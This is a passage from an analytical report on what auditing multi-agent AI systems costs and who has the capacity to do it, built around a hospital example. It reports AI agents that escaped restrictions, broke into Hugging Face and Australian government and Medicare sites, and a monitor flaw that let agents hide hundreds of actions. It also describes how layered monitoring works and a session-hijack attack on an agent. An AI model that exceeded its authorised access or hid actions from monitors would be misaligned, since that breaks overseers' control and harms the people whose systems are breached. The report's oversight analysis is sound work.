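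Results are mixed on whether AI judges favour agents built on other models from the same company. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four AI judges favoured agents from their own model family when rating how the agents handled complaints, though GPT-5 did so the least. *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judges. Opus raised the scores of Claude agents by 0.75 points more than those of other agents, on a seven-point scale, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. *PieArena* (2026) found only small effects of this kind in negotiations.

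However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a judge from the same model family as a multi-agent system that maintains documentation. The judge preferred the system's work more often than a panel of judges from other families did on one measure, and less often on another. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), two Claude judges agreed with each other no more than they did with judges from other developers.

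Nearly all these studies measured the quality of answers, not misconduct, and a bias that is harmless in a ranking can matter in an audit. If an auditor is slightly more lenient towards every agent from its own developer, it still ranks those agents in the same order relative to each other, but more of their bad runs score too low to trigger an alarm.

If an auditor raised fewer alarms about its own developer's agents, that would not prove bias, because those agents might behave better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that simple comparisons of quality ratings can confuse favouritism with a real difference in quality. A fair test would need auditors and agents from at least two developers, with people labelling the agents' misconduct. Researchers could then compare how much misconduct each auditor missed in each developer's agents. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the question but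 have not yet reported results.

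## What oversight costs in computing, storage and staff

An AI auditor costs money each time it reads a trace, and people have to check the alarms it raises. The hospital's monthly cost of oversight, C, has four parts:

C = NTkp + Gs + Rx + Ahw

The first term is the cost of reading, where N is the number of runs, T the number of tokens in each trace, k the number of times an auditor reads each trace, and p the price per token. In the storage term, G is the amount of data and s the price of keeping it for a month. R is the number of reruns and x the cost of each. A is the number of alarms that people check, h the hours each alarm takes, and w the hourly cost of staff.

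### The hospital's bill

Suppose, for round numbers, that the hospital discharges 10,000 patients a month, somewhat more than the 200 a day in earlier examples. A record in version A contains the inputs, the score and the nurse's decision and is 2,000 tokens long, while a trace in version B is 300,000. If an AI auditor reads everything once at $2 per million tokens, the reading costs $40 a month for version A and $6,000 for version B.

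Trace length is the most uncertain of these assumptions. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a three-agent system under a strict budget used an average of 8,152 tokens on easy questions and 16,389 on hard ones. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were often many millions of tokens long. Reading 10,000 traces would cost about $330 if each were as long as the average hard-question run, and $100,000 if each were 5 million tokens long. The hospital should measure its own traces before it sets a budget.

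Storage is cheap by comparison. At about four characters per token, version B produces 12 gigabytes of traces a month. If a gigabyte costs two cents a month, keeping a full year of traces costs about $3 a month. Saving fifty one-megabyte screenshots per run as well would raise that to about $120. At these prices, the hospital would need a reason other than storage costs to delete traces, such as patients' privacy.

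Rerunning a system can cost as much as reading its records. The auditor can check a version A score by adding up the points again, but for a 30-step version B run, the step-by-step test described earlier takes about as much computing as 300 full runs. If a run costs $2, explaining one failure this way costs $600, and explaining ten a month costs $6,000. Testing only a few suspected steps, as Chen and colleagues did, would cost far less.

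Running an agent costs more than reading its trace because the agent processes its whole history again at every step. If each of n steps adds g tokens, the trace contains gn tokens, but the agent processes about gn(n + 1)/2 in total. With 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the agent processes about 210,000 tokens to produce a trace of 20,000. Providers usually discount repeated text, which reduces the difference in cost, but they also usually charge more for text that the model writes, so the difference grows again.

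The last term is staff time. If the auditor flags 5% of runs, the false-alarm rate that METR considered manageable, staff have to check 500 alarms a month. At 45 minutes each, this takes 375 hours, or more than two full-time jobs, and costs $18,750 at $50 an hour.

| Monthly cost | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every record once | $40 | $6,000 |
| Keeping a year of records | 2 cents | $3 |
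| Reruns to explain ten failures | $0 | $6,000 |
| Checking 500 alarms | $4,167 | $18,750 |
| Total | $4,207 | $30,753 |

The table assumes that an alarm in version A takes only ten minutes to check because the record is so short. Under that assumption, version B costs about seven times as much to oversee. Its traces are 150 times as long, so counting tokens alone would greatly exaggerate the difference in cost.

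In version B, staff cost more than reading if an hour of their time costs more than $16. At $50 an hour, each alarm costs $37.50 and each reading 60 cents, so staff cost more than reading if the auditor flags more than 1.6% of runs. Reading becomes the larger expense if the auditor reads every trace more than three times, or if the average trace is longer than about 940,000 tokens. An investigation can easily need more than three readings. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches over their transcripts, and twelve readings of the hospital's traces would cost $72,000.

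The formula leaves out one-off costs, such as having people label ordinary runs to measure the auditor's false-positive rate. Labelling 1,000 runs at 45 minutes each takes 750 hours, or $37,500. A clinic with 500 discharges a month would need about as many labels as the hospital, so it would pay far more per patient.

### How many tokens extra agents and guards use

Part of version B's cost comes from running several agents. Anthropic reports, in its account of its research system, that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so several agents use almost four times as many tokens as one. The ratio was smaller in Zou and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, where four agents that exchanged text wrote about twice as many tokens as a single agent. Both ratios can vary, because agents usually use more tokens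 when a developer gives them a larger budget.

Checking agents while they work adds to the computing required. In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on AgentsNet, a set of five coordination problems such as agreeing on one value or choosing a leader. They made some agents supply false or misleading information and counted all the tokens used, including those for repeating work after a guard found a fault.

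| Guard | Overall score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no guard | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no guard | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Debate between agents | 0.866 | 76.1 |

PeerGuard inspects the agents in every round, while BRA-Audit has a fixed number of checks and places them where an unchecked error would spread furthest. In this comparison, BRA-Audit used 17.2% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate. Its largest reported saving, 40.6%, comes from other tasks. These savings are relative to guards that use many tokens. BRA-Audit still used 38% more tokens than the attacked system without a guard, and about twice as many as the system without an attack. The two guards that used the most tokens also had the highest scores,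 so some of the saving came with slightly worse results.

To place its checks, BRA-Audit gives each output u a weight:

w(u) = (rounds since the last check of u's agent) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on u)

For each output v, it then adds up the weights of v itself and of every earlier output that can reach v without going through a check. The sum over all outputs is the unchecked exposure, J. BRA-Audit adds the check that reduces J most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up its budget.

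Suppose version B's four agents work in a chain, each using the previous one's output. If every agent had a check in the last round, their outputs have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A check removes the combined weight of everything up to that point from each later output.

| Check on | Reduction in J, all agents checked last round | Reduction in J, record agent not checked for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
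| Record agent | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Risk agent | 7 × 2 = 14 | 15 × 2 = 30 |
| Booking agent | 9 × 1 = 9 | 17 × 1 = 17 |
| Writing agent | 0 | 0 |

BRA-Audit would normally check the risk agent first. The auditor would then also read the record agent's work, since nothing had checked it, and that work is a good place to catch a missing diagnosis. If the record agent had gone three rounds without a check, BRA-Audit would check it first.

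The weights reflect how far an error can spread, not how much harm it does. No later output depends on a letter to a patient, so the letter gets the lowest weight, even though the hospital cannot take it back. BRA-Audit always checks the agent that produces the final result, which would cover the letter, but it might skip a booking agent that acts midway through a run and cancels a patient's operation. The hospital would have to add a fixed check before every action that it cannot undo. The scheduler also needs a record of which output depended on which, so it can save tokens only where developers have already set up good tracing.

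Monitoring can offset some of the computing it uses by ending runs early when they are likely to fail. Li and colleagues gave their three agents 165 research questions and watched for signals that take little computing to detect, such as repeated searches, failing tools or a lack of new information. Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 had triggered a warning. In those 56, an average of 58.1% of the tokens came after the first warning. If these runs were of average length, stopping them at that point would have saved about a fifth of all tokens.

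But stopping every run at its first warning would also have ended 27 of the 98 runs that gave a usable answer. (Some of those answers were probably wrong, since only 12 of 30 sampled usable answers were correct.) Li and colleagues therefore suggest using warnings to redirect the agents. They tried this on only ten tasks, and just one of the failed runs had a warning, so the trial provides almost no evidence of how much redirection saves.

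### Screening everything as it happens

An organisation can reduce the cost of live monitoring by screening activity with a method that needs little computing, and using a larger model only on what the screen flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. When they flag something, a reviewer model reads the recent reasoning and tool calls, and an investigating agent examines what the reviewer flags. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Activity from the most advanced training runs and internal coding agents goes straight to the reviewer.

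The hospital can't put probes in a model it rents, but it could use a small text classifier to choose which runs the main auditor reads. If the classifier flagged 10% of runs and the hospital also sent the auditor 5% of the rest, the auditor would read 14.5% of the traces. The reading bill would fall from $6,000 to $870, plus the cost of the classifier, which may vary widely. Anthropic reports that the first version of its own classifiers, which screen chats for help with dangerous weapons, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and that a later version added about 1%.

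This saving means missing some cases. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 runs each month involve misconduct and the classifier flags 45 of them. The random 5% would include one of the missed cases about once every four months. A random sample can reveal what the probes are missing at OpenAI's volume, but the hospital would need years to gather enough cases.

Live monitoring also needs people on call. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026, the system flagged an agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. At $50 an hour, keeping one person on duty for all of the about 730 hours in a month costs $36,500, which is more than the hospital's whole bill in the earlier table. This cost is the same however few alarms there are.

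OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their restrictions and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system. An alert after 30 minutes would also be too late for the hospital, where the letter with the wrong date went out 30 seconds after the run started, so a check on such a letter has to come before the agent can send it.

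### OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching the records of its training and test runs for other cases in which agents had interfered with outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe such activity the company has found so far. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports, from an OpenAI update of 30 September 2026, that the records amount to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. The search uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs over $500,000 a day.

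The two figures are consistent, since $500,000 a day for 7,000 processors is about $3 per processor per hour, a plausible rate. Both come from OpenAI, however, and cover only computing. One day of the search costs more than the $400,000 in credits that Wijk and colleagues used for their whole investigation.

Even this budget can't pay for a close reading of everything. If all 50 petabytes were plain text, they would contain about 12.5 quadrillion tokens, which would cost $25 billion to read at the hospital's price of $2 per million. At $500,000 a day, OpenAI would need 137 years to spend that much. The estimate is rough, because some of the data may not be text, agents' histories contain a lot of repetition, and OpenAI doesn't pay retail prices for its own models. But it shows why the search has to be selective. According to Zahn, OpenAI starts with a broad search, narrows the results in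 three passes with AI models, and only then has human investigators look at each case. An incident that the broad search misses never reaches the later passes or the investigators.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or made its services less available, and also in doubtful cases, so a notice doesn't prove that an agent reached private data. If the search cost $500,000 a day in its first month, the computing came to about $15 million, or $150,000 for each organisation notified.

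The search was also slow. Agents accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation in June. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August during its review, and the agencies learned of it between 10 and 24 September. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by 5 October the number of affected Australian bodies had risen to six, and that OpenAI was still working through its records month by month. The delay in the sixth case, which involved data on bushfires in New South Wales, was attributed to the amount of data. OpenAI expects to find more cases, and *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (The Business Times) reports that the company expects the review to take months. Six months at the present rate would cost about $90 million.

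Most organisations will never have so many records. At 12 gigabytes a month, the hospital would take about 350,000 years to reach 50 petabytes. OpenAI's experience is more relevant as an example of what it costs to look for misconduct after a run, which is more expensive than catching it during the run.

### What a sample can find

An auditor who can't afford to read everything can read a random sample. If a behaviour occurs in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen runs is

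1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction q of runs, an auditor who samples n runs at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), which is close to 3/q when q is small. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore requires a sample of about 3,000.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost with an AI auditor | Cost with people |
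|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $179 | $11,213 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,797 | $112,313 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $17,974 | $1.1 million |

The costs assume the hospital's 60 cents per reading and 45 minutes of staff time per run, and a reader that recognises the behaviour every time. A reader that recognises it in 80% of cases needs about 3,740 runs to find a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000. To find one that occurs in one run in 10,000, the hospital would have to read everything for three months.

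By the same arithmetic, if an auditor reads 300 runs and finds nothing, the behaviour could still occur in up to 1% of runs, which is 100 patients a month at this hospital. It makes sense to read every run that contains something risky, such as a cancelled operation or a failed booking, and a random sample of the rest. The hospital has to analyse the two groups separately, because the risky runs are a poor guide to how often ordinary ones go wrong.

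Random samples of single runs are much worse at finding coordination. If an auditor reads 5% of runs, the chance that the sample includes both runs in an exchange is 0.05², or 0.25%. Even a 30% sample contains only 9% of the pairs. In the earlier example of two booking agents competing for the same clinic slots, an auditor who read one agent's run in a 5% sample would nearly always miss the other's, and each run is harmless on its own.

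Comparing every pair of runs is impractical. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 agents communicated in that case. They form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. If each agent's transcript had 5 million tokens and reading cost $2 per million tokens, reading every transcript once would cost $12,000, while reading every pair side by side would cost $14.4 million.

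It is far cheaper to look for a resource that the agents share. The 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 notes and messages, and if these averaged 100 tokens each, reading them all once would cost $14. The investigators also had to sort the board and consult the transcripts, but the amount of work depended on the number of files and transcripts, not on the number of pairs. At the hospital, the auditor could choose a few clinic days at random and read every run that used the calendar on those days. This works only if someone has logged the shared resource.

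### Cheaper tokens and more of them

The price of reading a token may well continue to fall, but the cost of oversight also depends on how many tokens the auditor reads. If the price halves every year and the number of tokens doubles, the hospital's bill stays at $6,000. The hospital may use agents for more patients, add agents to each run, let them reason for longer, or have the auditor read each trace more often, and these increases multiply. With twice as many runs, traces three times as long, and two readings instead of one, the auditor would read twelve times as many tokens, so the bill would stay the same even if the price fell to a twelfth.

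Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of staff. If token prices fell by 90% and nothing else changed, reading traces would cost $600 a month, but checking alarms would still cost $18,750. Longer traces can increase the staff cost. In the earlier example of an auditor that reads traces in pieces, going from 20 pieces per run to 60 would raise the share of harmless runs it flags from 18% to 45%. With 10,000 runs a month, false alarms would rise from about 1,800 to about 4,500, and the time spent checking them would rise from about 1,400 hours to about 3,400.

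The hospital could use some of its token savings to pay for the second auditor described earlier, which rereads only the flagged runs. With the same error rates and 50 bad runs among the 10,000, the second auditor would cut the number of alarms from about 540 to 57, assuming the two auditors' errors were independent. The extra reading would cost about $320 and save up to $18,000 in staff time, but the hospital would miss about eight more bad runs a month.

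## Who has the capacity to audit

A hospital that can pay about $30,000 a month for oversight may still be unable to audit its agents. Besides money, an auditor needs traces, access to the model, people who can interpret the results and, if a supplier refuses to cooperate, a legal right to the supplier's records, and no party has all of these.

| Party | Traces | Access to the model | Computing | Expert staff | Power to demand records |
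|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training and test runs, and part of its customers' runs | Full | Thousands of processors | Many, including the people who trained the model | Over its own staff |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer shares | What the developer permits | Bought, or donated by the developer | A few specialists | None |
| Public institute | What the developer shares | Mostly by voluntary agreement | Varies | Specialists in AI and security | Usually none |
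| Regulator, court or parliament | What it can order | What it can order | Little | Few | Yes, within its own country |
| Large deployer, such as a bank | Its own logs, while suppliers hold the rest | A customer's access | Bought | Security staff, few specialists in agents | Through contracts |
| Small deployer, such as a charity | Whatever the product saves | A customer's access | Little | Often none | Weak, because it buys on standard terms |

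### Developers, evaluators and public bodies

OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors just to search its old records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now goes to improving alignment, or making models do what people intend. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Anthropic told the same committee it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government websites. An outsider could not confirm that result without the transcripts.

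Independent evaluators work on a much smaller scale. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit but would pay for only 142 days of OpenAI's search. Evaluators also lack settled methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that multi-agent systems have many more sources of variation in their results than single models, and calls the situation "a mess".

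Public institutes have expertise that companies find useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and about half of their attempts to take over a user's session succeeded. But CAISI worked under a voluntary agreement, so OpenAI could have declined the test.

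Courts, regulators and parliaments can compel a company to answer, but they are unlikely to have the staff or computing to read millions of traces. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". National powers are also limited when the company is abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the Australian committee and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

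Large companies have money but often lack the systems to monitor their agents. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch credit histories and look for compliance risks. Even if the bank pays to log every step, the records are spread across several companies that do not share them. The bank also needs reviewers who can tell a defensible judgment about a client from a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts.

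### Hospitals that don't test simple tools

Many hospitals do not thoroughly check even tools like version A's risk score. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey to see whether hospitals used their own patients' data to test predictive models for accuracy, test them for bias, and monitor them after introduction. Of the hospitals that used such models, 46.7% did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three for most of them.

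The same survey shows which hospitals do the checks. Among hospitals with predictive models built into their electronic records, the percentages below are the share that checked most or all of their models.

| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
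| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Uses the market-leading records software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other records software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

For accuracy, the gap between hospitals in a system and independent hospitals is 35 percentage points, while the gap by size is only 9. A small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts, which may matter more than how many beds it has. These are raw comparisons, though, and the groups overlap, since independent hospitals may also be more likely to use less common records software.

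The true rates may be lower. One person answered for each hospital, and the percentages exclude respondents who did not know (15% for accuracy and 21% for bias). A "yes" also does not show how good the test was.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals unsure who made their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect a change in how people answered the question, but a hospital that can't name its model's supplier would struggle to get records from it.

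The survey is therefore evidence that limited resources prevent audits of simple tools too. Version A is easier to audit than version B, but someone at the hospital still has to compare its scores with patient outcomes.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

An organisation with no agents of its own may still need to audit someone else's. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

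| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
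| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

For about two-thirds of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI is not known to have recorded the breach. Better monitoring could have shortened that period. The other 29 days passed because OpenAI decided to wait. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the committee that the company should have informed the agency sooner, even with partial information.

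Services Australia had some capacity to audit the agent because it had its own server logs. After the email, its staff searched them for signs that the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. But they had not noticed the break-in when it happened, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. The staff also could not tell from the logs why the agent had broken in or what it had done elsewhere.

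The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the flaw stayed open for 88 days, during which someone who wanted to cause damage could have used it.

OpenAI says it has since changed its practice. According to KBC, the company now monitors models in training in real time, and it told the government of New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours. That is a great improvement if the 48 hours began with the break-in, but the break-in could have happened much earlier if they began when OpenAI discovered it.

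### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to different terms.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report on that arrangement. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

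| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Evidence | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others |
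| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic may ask for removals in narrow categories such as customer data | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
| Explaining what is missing | METR may describe the removals and say whether it considers them justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may exist only in employees' memories.

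Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to those messages could have mattered a great deal after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings about the message board and misjudged them, and agents' transcripts would not show who had discussed the warnings. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

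The scope is also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a training run that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments primarily checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Even narrow access can produce useful findings. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The public can read only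 a broad summary of their 61-page report, and the two organizations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way bank regulators station permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison is accurate about daily access, but a bank inspector represents a public authority and the bank can't remove the inspector, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic also has lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

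Relations between evaluators and companies are already strained. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

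Evaluators can also depend on a laboratory for money. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Nonprofits that raise their own funds avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the laboratory for access.

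None of these evaluators will examine the hospital's agents. They may find that a model tends to falsify records, which would be useful to know before buying it, but they won't find out whether the hospital's writing agent received the right date.

### Independent investigations after an incident

METR proposed a different remedy in July 2026, before its work on the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder describes the proposal in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would record every case in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst cases, or at least review it in depth.

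The investigators would first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. For this they would need to

- run the models themselves in similar situations,
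- read complete transcripts,
- interview staff, and
- search the training data for similar behaviour.

METR also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the data caused it, but retraining a large model could be extremely expensive.

The Hugging Face investigation met only part of this standard, because investigators could not run the internal model or examine why training had produced the behaviour. METR's new assessment at OpenAI comes closer in one respect, since METR may run versions of the model saved during training and choose its own experiments. But METR had also asked to investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and the agreement covers a training run instead.

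METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Services Australia needed to know within hours whether to close its portal, so a long investigation can't replace a quick notice. METR accepts this trade-off and suggests narrower first inquiries that would publish basic facts sooner.

A bigger weakness is that a company has to agree to the investigation. The company would also keep the list of cases from which someone picks the worst, and it can only list what its monitors have found. Nobody would open an investigation of this size over one incorrect hospital letter, so deployers would still have to handle most failures in everyday use themselves.

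### Going without, or going unaudited

Small organisations that can't audit complex systems may either do without them or use them unchecked. Everson and colleagues found both responses to generative AI among hospitals in 2024.

| Checks on most predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
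| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals that did few checks were more likely to wait, but over a quarter of them had gone ahead. Among independent hospitals, 68.8% were in the last column, compared with 32.4% of hospitals in a system. Once Everson and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as records software supplier and experience with predictive models, independence made no clear difference. Independent hospitals may be waiting partly because their software supplier offers them less, not only because they lack auditors.

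Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Their study did not measure local testing, so it is unclear whether that testing kept up with adoption.

The survey did measure what hospitals use AI for, and the list includes all four jobs in version B. About 33% of hospitals used AI to summarise records for handovers between nurses, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients, 53% to help with scheduling, and 42% to write messages to patients. As far as the survey shows, these are mostly separate tools. But a supplier could link them in a software update, and the hospital would then have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one.

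There is less evidence about charities and councils. Nemkova and colleagues surveyed papers on AI agents for social good, and only a quarter reported any real-world use, even a small test. Systems built on LLMs were no less likely to reach that stage than older kinds of agents. With only 28 such papers, this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that these systems go unused because LLMs in particular are hard to audit.

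### Sharing the work

Free, publicly funded computing would reduce the hospital's monthly bill in the earlier example from $30,753 to $18,753, and nearly all of the remainder is staff time. Independent evaluators would gain more, because they would no longer have to accept computing credits from the company they are investigating. However, the Hugging Face investigators also needed a version of OpenAI's model without its security filters, which a public computing centre could not supply unless OpenAI agreed.

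Small organisations could also share the labelling of ordinary runs, which costs about $37,500 for 1,000 runs. If 20 hospitals used the same system in the same way and split the cost equally, each would pay $1,875. But if one hospital gave its agents different instructions or had very different patients, the shared false-positive rate could be badly wrong for that hospital.

An audit firm could do the labelling, check alarms and spread the cost over many clients. But the hospital would be paying for its own audit, and a firm that wanted to keep its contract might be reluctant to report bad news. A firm that also sold agents, or worked for their developer, would have a further conflict of interest. The firm could see only the logs that the hospital's contract with the supplier allowed.

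For this reason, Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for traces that shows which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. An auditor could then combine records from several suppliers without writing new software for each. They also advise organisations not to wait for this format, and to concentrate monitoring where mistakes do the most harm.

Shared records of incidents would help organisations learn from failures elsewhere. A hospital, for example, could look up faults that other hospitals had found in the same booking agent. METR has shown that such records can be compiled across competing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions.

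The Medicare case suggests that such a collection would have gaps. The head of security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He had reasons to be careful while his team was still repairing the site, but a prompt warning would have helped other organisations with the same flaw. Nine days after the email, a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute and was told it had not. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. This would make the record more complete, but it would still miss breaches that go unnoticed.

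### The case for concentrating audits

Some concentration of audit capacity is desirable. Much of the cost is fixed, since tracing software, labelled runs and trained staff cost nearly as much for a small clinic as for a large hospital. The difference between independent hospitals and members of a system is consistent with a central team spreading those costs. Skilled auditors are also scarce. CAISI's staff succeeded against ChatGPT Agent because they understood both ordinary software flaws and how to hijack an agent, and few hospitals could hire people who know both.

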